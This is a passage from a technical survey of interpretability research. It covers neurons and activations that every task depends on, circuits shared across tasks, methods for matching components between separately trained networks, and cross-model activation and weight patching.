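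This may also explain why Han and colleagues found that language tasks have neurons in common, while Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found no such group when they measured overlap, even with neuron circuits. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle needed about a quarter of the heads and MLP blocks to reach 85% faithfulness, and their neuron circuits were closer to that size than to the 1% to 3% typical of their edge circuits. Two random sets of a quarter of all units each overlap by 14%. With sets this large, a difference between the highest-scoring neurons would be hard to see. Their models were also smaller, and their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream's inputs, which many components write to. Testing each circuit on the other tasks did separate formal from functional tasks, perhaps because that test depends most on the units with the largest effects.

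## Components that every task depends on

Some of the overlap between circuits may come from components that the network needs to process any text. Suppose two circuits have ten components each and share only four, all of this kind. They overlap in 4 of 16 distinct components, or 25%. The circuit for any third task will also include those four, and leaving them out reduces the overlap to zero. Such components may also partly explain the low specificity that Li and Subramani found for circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

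### A few neurons that can wreck a model

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such components directly. They measured damage by perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

Here T is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

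They ran each model on one 30-token passage from Wikipedia, then on 100 copies with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings. Each neuron s got a score equal to the average change in its activation:

Imp(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ |Aₛ(x) − Aₛ(x + αεᵢ)|,

where K is 100, the noise scale α is 5, and εᵢ is a fresh draw of standard normal noise. They then set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and stopped once the perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

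In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons. The table gives the perplexity of five of these models on a larger set of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
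| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

(In their abstract, Qin and colleagues attribute the jump of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but their results show it only for Gemma-7B.)

Guessing uniformly among Gemma-7B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 256,000. The masked model's perplexity is far higher, so it must be putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. Three masked models of about 70 billion parameters also scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, including a four-option test where guessing would score about 25%, because they had stopped giving usable answers. For example, when asked for the capital of France, the masked Llama model produced a row of slashes. The damage is so broad that this failure is not evidence about how the model recalls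 capitals.

### Whether these neurons are universal

Qin and colleagues describe critical neurons as "fundamental and universal". Across their models, these neurons are few, tend to be in the first and last layers, and mostly belong to the MLP down-projection, the matrix that turns a block's hidden neurons back into an update to the residual stream. Qin and colleagues did not test whether critical neurons in different models have the same function.

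The pattern also varies across models. In Qwen2.5-32B, masking 45 neurons raised perplexity about 14-fold, and the search found no set that raised it a hundredfold, even with 1,000 neurons. The 21 models are not independent either, because six are DeepSeek-R1 "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by further training existing Qwen and Llama models.

The neurons found in one model also matter in related models. Masking the seven neurons from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at the same positions in Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, both base models, raised the base models' perplexity from about 4 to over 20 million. Because these models are related, the result doesn't establish universality.

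For a given model, the search also returned the same neurons for all 16 passages, which were in five languages. This may be due as much to the noise as to the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is probably much larger than the embeddings of most of these models, so the noisy copies would contain little of the original passage. In the one model where Qin and colleagues varied the noise, the number of critical neurons fluctuated until the standard deviation reached 5.

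They also found that perplexity stays near normal as they mask more neurons, then suddenly explodes. They infer that the critical neurons form a tightly coupled circuit. But they masked the neurons cumulatively in ranked order, so the curve would look the same if the third neuron alone were responsible. The first two would then count as critical only because they ranked higher.

### Massive activations and super weights

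The score measures the absolute change in an activation, so it favors neurons with large activations. A neuron whose activation is normally 2,000 and changes by 5% scores 100, while one that flips from 1 to −1 scores 2.

Language models do contain a few values of that size. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B while it read short sentences. At a middle layer, about 40,000 values had a median size of 0.2, but up to four were enormous, with the largest above 2,000. These enormous values always occupied the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

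The researchers then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Setting them to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and lowered accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages changed neither measure. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

The model needs the massive activations, but they carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues found that later attention heads put most of their attention on the tokens that have these activations, and they argue that the model uses this to add a constant to each head's output. When they gave a model explicit constants for this purpose and trained it from scratch, massive activations did not develop. If two tasks depend on such a constant, that shows only that both run on the same network.

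Several findings connect massive activations to the down-projection, where Qin and colleagues found most of the critical neurons they identified. *House of Cards* (2024) traces massive activations to the hidden neurons of an early MLP block. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single coordinate of the input to one such block controls whether they appear. When that coordinate crosses a threshold, the block's output becomes a mixture of a few columns of the down-projection matrix that have the shape of a massive activation.

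Earlier researchers also found "super weights", single parameters in down-projection matrices whose removal can wreck a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms this in two OLMo models. In some other models, removing the largest weights had no effect, so size alone doesn't show that a weight is critical.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) comes closest to connecting these results. In one vision-language model with 32 layers, masking four neurons caused collapse, while masking random neurons had a negligible effect. Two of the four are in the second layer and two are in the second-to-last. Massive activations appear and fade at about the same layers in LLaMA2-7B, which also has 32 layers.

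It therefore seems likely that many of the critical neurons in Qin and colleagues' study produce or remove massive activations. Their rescaling experiment points the same way. In Llama-3.3-70B, they multiplied the seven neurons' activations by different factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.85 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of these neurons did far less harm than silencing them. If they carried information about the text to later layers, reversing their sign should probably have done at least as much harm. The model seems to need a signal that is large enough, and the signal's exact value matters little.

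Activation size alone evidently doesn't pick out the critical neurons, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. When Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by size instead of by their own score, masking up to 1,000 of them did much less damage than masking the seven. Their score may do better because it favors large activations that appear or disappear when noise makes the tokens unrecognizable.

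It is also unclear what they count as a "neuron". They report over 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues count 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, and a model 18 times larger would have a few million, so the 1.1 billion must include something else. A neuron "in the down-projection" could be one of the matrix's inputs, which are hidden neurons in the usual sense, or one of its outputs, which are coordinates of the update to the residual stream. Zeroing an output could directly delete a massive activation.

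### Heads that support all twelve tasks in GPT-2 small

A component that every task uses may also perform computation that those tasks need. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tasks in GPT-2 small without using corrupted prompts. For each task they took 100 prompts, reworded each in five ways, and computed how small changes in the model's weights would affect the task's loss. Averaging over the rewordings removes much of the effect of phrasing. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions that these averages share across prompts. An attention head is important for a task if its weights contribute heavily to those directions, and it counts as shared if the directions agree between tasks.

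Zhang and colleagues classified nine heads, all in the first three layers, as "universal". They tested these heads by keeping only the part of the residual stream that lies along the heads' directions. The logit difference rose on all 12 tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51, and each rise was at least 2.8 standard deviations above what random sets of the same size gave. Two later heads raised the logit difference by 0.32 and 0.40 on two number-comparison tasks, but lowered it or barely changed it on the other ten.

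The narrow result makes the broad one more credible because it shows that the test can separate tasks. But keeping a set of directions shows only that they contain useful information, not that the model would fail without the heads. Units also count as "universal" if they score in the top 10%, so some would qualify in any network. And the 12 tasks fall into about six kinds by the researchers' grouping, since they include three versions of subject-verb agreement and two of number comparison.

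### Neurons influential in seven applied tasks

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on three sets of legal questions and on math, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They used attribution patching to estimate how much setting each neuron to zero would change the probability of the right answer. Their neurons include coordinates inside attention layers as well as MLP neurons. They kept the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons for each task, then counted those kept for all seven tasks.

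| Model | Neurons per task | In all seven lists | Other tasks when one task's neurons are zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | Mostly unaffected |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | Mostly unaffected |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | Mostly unaffected |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | Nearly all collapse |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | Nearly all collapse |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | Collapse for most lists |
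| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | Collapse for most lists |

Almost no neuron would appear on all seven lists by chance. When Onami and colleagues removed the shared neurons from each list and zeroed the rest of the list, all seven models were impaired mainly on the task that the list came from. The shared neurons therefore seem to have caused most of the collapse on other tasks in the four models where it had occurred.

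The number of shared neurons is a poor guide to how much they matter. Gemma-3-12B has four times as many as Qwen3-8B, yet zeroing the neurons listed for one task in Gemma-3-12B left performance on the other tasks mostly intact. Perhaps zeroing a small minority of the shared neurons causes nearly all the damage, as in Qin and colleagues' models. Zeroing only the shared neurons, and then smaller groups of them, would test this.

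The accuracy figures are noisy, so the comparison supports only limited conclusions. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.76% on the two-option common-sense questions before any intervention, although guessing would score about 50%. Qwen3-8B's score on Swiss law rose from 14% to 44% when the researchers zeroed random neurons. In such cases, accuracy probably depends mostly on whether the model states its answer in the expected format.

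### Shared neurons that do nothing measurable

A neuron can appear in several circuits and still have little effect on any of them. In the model SmolLM3-3B, Liu and colleagues used their gradient-free score to list the neurons for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), tool use and writing code. Twenty-six neurons were on at least two of the three lists, and seven were on all three. Removing all 26 changed none of the behaviors. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons contribute weakly to many tasks, while the neurons that control a behavior are specific to it.

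The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, at least for sycophancy. Removing the top 200 sycophancy neurons in this model reduced measured sycophancy by only 5%, so a null result for a small subset of them is unsurprising.

### Telling general need from a shared method

A component that appears on several tasks' lists might supply a constant that the whole network needs, perform a step the tasks share, or have no real effect. Zeroing it can rule out the last possibility, but telling the first two apart takes further tests.

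| Test | If the component supplies a constant | If it performs a step the tasks share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero it and measure perplexity on ordinary text | Large rise | Small rise, unless most text needs the step |
| Zero it and try an unrelated task | The task fails | The task mostly survives |
| Replace it with its average | Almost no change | The tasks that need the step fail |
| Insert its value from another prompt | Almost no change | The answer shifts toward the other prompt's |

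If the last test works in both tasks, it gives the most direct evidence of a shared method, because it shows what information the component passes on. Merullo and colleagues took a step in this direction in their experiment with names and colors by checking whether one task's heads could steer the other's.

Components picked at random almost always have ordinary activations, so any component with a massive activation will look special beside them. A fairer control is a disturbance of the same size in the same place, as in the MambaVision study. Researchers can also exclude the generally needed components from both lists before measuring overlap, as Onami and colleagues did before testing specificity. But this could remove too much. An early head that detects repeated words may perform a real step of many tasks and also be necessary for most ordinary text, so it would fail the first two tests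 in the table and still pass the last two.

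## How components of two networks can be matched

Comparing circuits from two networks requires a rule for which components correspond. Matching components by position fails for networks trained separately, because many arrangements of a network's parts compute the same function.

### Swapping two neurons

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = 3h₁ + h₂.

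Input 2 gives y = 6, and input −2 gives y = 2. Now swap the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights:

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ + 3h₂.

The outputs are still 6 and 2, and the two networks agree on every other input. But on input 2, setting neuron 1 to zero lowers y from 6 to 0 in the first network and has no effect in the second. Someone who compared neuron 1 in both networks would wrongly conclude that they work differently.

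A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings. For one MLP block of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons, this is a number with more than 9,000 digits. The random starting weights favor none of these orderings, so training is equally likely to end in any of them. Even if two training runs produced the same circuit, the index numbers of its neurons would overlap only as much as random sets do. The same is true of attention heads within a layer.

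ReLU networks also allow rescaling. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but leaves the output unchanged, so activation sizes aren't directly comparable between networks either.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream allows even more freedom. Suppose it has two coordinates with values (3, 1), and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 0), which gives 3. Rotating both lists by 90 degrees turns the stream into (−1, 3) and the weights into (0, 1), and the neuron still gets 3. In general, for any rotation R, stream s and weights w,

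(Rw) · (Rs) = w · s.

Rotating the output of every component that writes to the stream doesn't change the network's function if the weights of every component that reads from it are rotated to match. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) calls this the lack of a "privileged basis". This works even with the rescaling step before each block, because rotation preserves the length of the stream's vector, but any separate multipliers for each coordinate must first be moved into the neighboring weights. The same coordinate can hold different values in the two networks, so zeroing coordinate 1 might remove a value of 3 from the original network and −1 from the rotated one.

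Because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, one can reorder those neurons but not mix them in this way.

### A test on separately trained transformers

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, tested whether real networks differ by such a rotation and published the results in 2026 in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and a paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. The main experiment used nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random starting point. The model's residual stream has 512 coordinates.

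McCann ran two copies on the same text and put their activations in tables A and B, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. A standard method called orthogonal Procrustes then finds the R that minimizes

‖BR − A‖,

the square root of the summed squared differences, where R must be a rotation or a reflection.

To test the fit, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild one network's activations from a few feature directions, then applied it to another network. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. The mean score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers without the rotation, and the scores were 0.85 to 0.99 with it.

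The rotations also looked random. The distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place, satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where d is the number of coordinates and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √1024 = 32. McCann measured 31.99 on average. This is roughly what one would expect, since random starting weights don't favor any direction.

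There are two reasons to doubt that a rotation explains all the differences. First, high explained variance is easy to achieve. In a much smaller bracket-matching model that McCann also studied, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations had an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from another network. A good score could therefore mean only that the rotation aligned the overall shape of the activations. Second, individual features matched less well. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44.

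Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each network, the autoencoders' feature directions nearly matched before any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers (1 means the same direction). If the networks differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 features should be below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their features barely changed during training.

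McCann has not tested models above 70 million parameters, and all the comparisons are between networks of the same design.

### Matching by index

Matching components by index is reasonable when one network was trained from the other, as with a fine-tuned copy. It assumes that the additional training adjusted the components without changing their roles. This assumption can be wrong. For example, one head in Pythia-160m stopped acting as a name-mover partway through training.

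Residual-stream coordinates may be less stable than heads or neurons. At layer 3 of one Pythia-70m run, McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found a distance ‖R − I‖ of 16.81. By the formula above, the average diagonal entry of R is about 0.72, so a typical coordinate axis had turned noticeably but still pointed mostly the same way. An autoencoder from one checkpoint scored −0.86 on the other before the rotation and 0.73 after it. McCann considers these results, which come from one layer of one run, the least certain part of the work.

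### Matching by correlated activity

For networks with no common origin, the oldest approach is to run both on the same inputs and pair neurons that are active at the same times. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

r = average of (a − ā)(b − b̄) / (σₐσ_b),

where a and b are the two neurons' activations, ā and b̄ their averages, and σₐ and σ_b their standard deviations. Multiplying either activation by a positive constant doesn't change r, so rescaled neurons still match.

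*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used two methods to match units by correlation across four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The first pairs each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if another unit is paired with the same one. The second requires one-to-one pairs and maximizes the total correlation. Suppose unit A has correlations of 0.9 with X and 0.3 with Y, while unit B has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. The first method pairs both A and B with X. The second pairs A with Y and B with X, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, even though A correlates most with X.

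Many units had no good match in the other network. In the first layer, 17% had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which would leave one unit without a match even though both networks represent the same thing.

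Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, used correlation to find important neurons. They trained 18 models, three for each of five target languages and three that reproduced English. They ranked each model's 500 neurons by their highest correlation with any neuron in another model. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 10% lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. Zeroing the bottom 10% lowered the score by 2 to 3 points.

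They ignored the sign of the correlation, which makes sense because reversing the signs of a neuron's activation and its outgoing weights leaves this kind of network's function unchanged. For example, one neuron in an English–Arabic model was active in one direction for present-tense verbs and in the other for past-tense verbs, and its best match in a French model had a correlation of −0.69. The two neurons may do the same job, but raising both activations would push the models toward opposite tenses.

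### How many neurons recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five training runs of GPT-2 over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match for any neuron will have some correlation by chance. To correct for this, they also looked for matches among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. The excess correlation of neuron i is

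ϱᵢ = average over other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture).

If a neuron's best correlations average 0.8 with neurons and 0.2 with mixtures, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. About 1.3% of neurons qualified in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) and in Pythia-160m, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

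Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, and most have a clear interpretation. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT-2 Medium has a universal neuron that responds to the letter on its own and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same network, so a neuron may have more than one good match in another network.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five runs of GPT-2 small through training. The share of neurons that counted as universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. This is higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.2%, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues compared models in pairs, so a neuron could qualify by matching well in just one other model. The choice of threshold matters much more. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons qualified with a threshold of 0.4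 and 2.4% with one of 0.6.

A low share doesn't show that the networks compute different things, because one network may spread over several neurons what another stores in one.

### Perturbing both neurons in a pair

A high correlation shows that two neurons respond to the same inputs, but their effects on the output depend on their outgoing weights. Suppose neurons u and v, in different networks, have identical activations on every input. If u's weight to the output is 2 and v's is 0.1, zeroing them when both activations are 3 lowers the output by 6 in one network and 0.3 in the other. The effects can also differ because one network has a duplicate neuron that compensates for the zeroed one, or because the two neurons' activations match on common text but not on the rare inputs that matter for the task.

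A direct test would perturb both:

1. Match the neurons using one collection of text.
2. On new prompts, patch each neuron in the first network with its value from a corrupted prompt, and record the change in the logit difference as a share of the full clean-to-corrupted change.
3. Do the same for its partner in the second network, using the same prompts.
4. Correlate the two lists of effects, then shuffle the partners within each layer and see how far the correlation falls.

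Shuffling within layers is a better control than choosing random neurons from any layer, because neurons in one layer may have larger effects than those in another, regardless of their role. If a neuron has close duplicates, the researcher should also patch the neuron and its duplicates as a group.

The ablations in the correlation studies test a weaker claim. Bau and colleagues showed that neurons with good counterparts matter in their own network, but did not compare the effects of ablating a neuron and its counterpart. Nandan and colleagues report a similar result for GPT-2 small, where zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions far more than zeroing all the others. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, which is hard to believe when the model can't do the indirect-object task without most of its MLP blocks. Their control group may have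 included only some of the other neurons.

McCann's bracket-matching models come closer to a direct test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* aligns four of them to a fifth by their weights, then compares the effects of ablating ten matched heads and MLP blocks. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 McCann had set as the standard. With only ten components, unrelated effects would produce a correlation stronger than 0.63 in either direction about one time in twenty. This is weak evidence of agreement, even though the models had identical input and output weights, which should have made matching easier.

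### Matching heads by role

Attention heads are easier to compare because their attention patterns are defined over the tokens in the prompt. If two models divide text into the same tokens, one can compare their patterns directly, even if their heads are in a different order or their residual streams are rotated relative to each other.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched attention heads between copies of the same small transformer. They tested 26 setups and trained 50 copies of most of them. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of each other copy whose attention over 100 prompts was most similar, measured by cosine similarity, and then averaged these similarities across the copies. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

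A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because attention weights are never negative and so the cosine similarity can't be either. Two heads that attend mostly to the first token will score as similar even if they distribute the rest of their attention differently. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer, so the high stability in those layers could be partly because many heads would have been acceptable matches.

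The other part of a head's role is the effect of removing it. The name-mover lookalikes in Pythia 1B attended to the right name, but removing them improved accuracy. Matching heads by the effect of removal can also mislead, because self-repair can hide a head's contribution and removing heads with different jobs can do equal damage. Matching this way also makes the perturbation test partly circular, unless the researcher checks the match with different tasks or a different kind of perturbation.

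The heads that are easiest to match may not be the ones that matter most. Bali and colleagues ablated each head and measured the rise in perplexity. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter slightly more than others in the same layer, although the correlations were small and noisy.

### Matching by relative depth

If two networks have different numbers of layers, researchers sometimes match layers by relative depth, so layer 6 of 12 would correspond to layer 12 of 24. This assumes that networks carry out the same stages at the same relative depth. Gurnee et al. and Bali et al. both found that the best matches were usually at similar depths, which gives the assumption some support among networks of the same design.

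*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) gives a counterexample. Wilam gave two code models, each with about seven billion parameters, prompts containing programming concepts, such as a "for" loop in Python or Rust. He looked for units in the MLP blocks' output that were active whenever the concept appeared, but not when its keyword occurred only in a comment, string or variable name. The share of such units peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek-Coder, or roughly 65% and 20% of the way through.

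The size of the gap may depend on the measurement. Wilam counted a unit as active in either model if its absolute value was above 0.5. If typical activations are larger in one model or grow faster from layer to layer, the peaks could be in different places even if the computations are in the same place.

The two models were more similar in which concepts had the most dedicated units, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. This comparison doesn't require matching neurons or layers, because it uses one number for each concept.

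### Comparing overlap tables

The same idea works for shared circuits, and Han and colleagues used it to compare six models. Researchers make a table for each network of the overlap between every pair of tasks, then correlate the tables from two networks. The networks can differ in size.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap in network 1 | Overlap in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
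| Addition and subtraction | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Addition and verb agreement | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Subtraction and verb agreement | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Pearson correlation between the columns is 0.95, mostly because both networks have one large overlap. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the values. Two of the three pairs of rows have the same order in both networks and the third is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. With three tasks, neither number means much. There are only six possible orders, so two unrelated tables would have the same order one time in six.

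Han and colleagues used 46 tasks, which give 1,035 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each task appears in 45 of them. A suitable test is to shuffle the task names in one table many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one.

The tables can also record causal effects. When Han and colleagues measured how much ablating each task's neurons harmed every other task, the average tau between models was 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the overlaps. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses tables of how faithfully each task's circuit performs the other tasks, and finds that the groupings of tasks are generally stable across five models.

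Similar tables can result from how researchers write the tasks. Li and Subramani found that circuits for multiple-choice tasks tended to overlap in every model, which could reflect the answer format. The comparison also fails if nearly all the circuits overlap. In the Gemma 2 models they tested, the EAP-IG circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect-object task were identical, and the circuits for every pair of tasks overlapped by at least 62%. Small differences between such large overlaps may be mostly noise.

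Networks with identical tables could still use different methods. One could compute addition and subtraction as movement along a number line, while another could look up the answers to both in the same memorized list.

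## Comparing networks that share an origin

When one network is a further-trained copy of another, researchers can compare them more directly than with overlap tables. They can copy an activation from one network into the other and check whether it still serves the same function. This is called cross-model patching.

### How cross-model patching works

Suppose a base network answers 60% of some questions correctly and a fine-tuned copy answers 80%. To find where the improvement arises, a researcher can take these steps:

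1. Give both networks the same prompt and save the fine-tuned network's activations.
2. Run the base network again, replacing one component's activation with the saved activation of the same component in the fine-tuned network.
3. Let the base network's later layers recompute, and record the answer.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and calculate how much of the gap has closed:

score = (patched − base) / (fine-tuned − base).

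If the patch raises accuracy to 75%, the score is 15 / 20 = 0.75. Cross-model patching compares two networks on the same prompt, unlike ordinary activation patching, which compares two prompts in one network. A component therefore scores zero if its activation is the same in both networks, even if it is essential to the task.

The patch can work only if both networks encode information the same way. Suppose a later component in the base network reads two coordinates of the residual stream with weights (1, 0). If fine-tuning has strengthened an earlier component's output from (1, 0) to (3, 0), copying that output into the base network raises the reading from 1 to 3. But if the fine-tuned network writes the same signal as (0, 3), the reading falls to 0, even though the copied output contains the information.

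Researchers usually can't match components by index across separately trained networks. They usually can between a base network and its fine-tuned copy, though longer training can break the match. So if patching an activation from the copy into the base network fails, the activation may lack the information or may encode it in a form the base network can't use.

*Specialist Mediators* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which fine-tuning changes only a few components. Copying those components' activations into the original network reproduces the fine-tuned network on every input, because the other components compute the same thing in both networks. Fine-tuning usually spreads its changes more widely, so copying the activations of a few components recovers the fine-tuned network only approximately.

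### Tracking objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching to explain a side effect of training on arithmetic. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". Two versions of the language model Llama-7B whose further training consisted of sums did this task better than the original.

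They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then ran the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, setting all other heads to their average activations and leaving the MLP blocks intact.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
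| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a low-rank adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without an adapter | 82% | 72% |

A low-rank adapter is a small trainable addition to a model's fixed weights. The original circuit accounts for 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. In the two arithmetic models, the original circuit scores higher than the full Llama-7B.

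The circuit works mainly by position. Some heads compute the correct box's position in the list, "position transmitters" carry that information to the end of the prompt, and "value fetchers" use it to find the object and copy its name. To test this, Prakash and colleagues patched the position heads with activations from a prompt about the third box in a different list. The model then tended to name the third object in the original list. The same groups of heads had the same roles in all four models.

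The researchers copied the outputs of one group of attention heads at a time from each arithmetic model into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also greatly improved its accuracy. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

The position-transmitter result is better evidence for this than the value-fetcher result. The value fetchers write the object's name into the output, so their activations already reflect every improvement earlier in the network. After the position transmitters are patched, Llama-7B's own value fetchers still have to use the improved signal to find the object.

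Prakash and colleagues also searched for a circuit in Goat-7B and found 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72. If the heads in each group had been chosen at random, only about four would have matched. They took the larger circuit as a sign that fine-tuning had added components, but its size partly reflects their choice to start with 90 candidate heads in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat-7B before removing the unhelpful ones.

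Another result from Prakash and colleagues suggests that many of the extra heads were already useful. Llama-7B reached 77% accuracy when they ran only Goat-7B's circuit in it, compared with 66% for the full Llama-7B model. Some of the heads outside that circuit must have been lowering accuracy. This supports the view that fine-tuning built on what was already there, but it weakens the claim that fine-tuning recruited new heads. They studied only one task and note that other tasks and models may behave differently.

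### Using a signal and computing it

A successful patch shows that the base network can use a signal, but the base network may be unable to compute that signal itself. Consider a network with three steps:

h = wx, g = h, y = 2g.

Let w be 1 in the base network and 3 in the fine-tuned one. On input x = 1, the base network has g = 1 and y = 2, while the fine-tuned network has g = 3 and y = 6. Copying g = 3 into the base network gives y = 6, a perfect score of 1. So the base network's last step can use the larger value, but with w = 1 the network does not produce that value from this input.

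The score doesn't show where the fine-tuned network learned to compute the signal either. Fine-tuning changed only w, and the rule g = h is the same in both networks. Yet copying h and copying g both give a score of 1, because both activations carry the effect of the change. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream after the last layer leaves the base network with almost nothing to do except convert the fine-tuned network's result into words.

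### Moving weights instead of activations

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by copying a component's weights from the fine-tuned network into the base network. In the example above, copying w raises y from 2 to 6, while copying the rule for g changes nothing, so the change is in the first step.

They applied the method to instruction following in three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters or without commas. Whether a response follows such an instruction depends on many tokens, so a single logit difference is a poor measure. Instead, they took the tuned model's average activation on prompts with the instruction and subtracted its average on the same prompts without it. This gave a direction in the residual stream. Their measure F is the similarity between a model's activation and that direction,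 and a component's score is

(F(base with the component's tuned weights) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base)).

They also ran cross-model activation patching with the same measure. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching gave its highest scores mostly to attention heads in the middle layers. Weight patching gave more of its high scores to neurons in early layers, and few components scored high with both methods.

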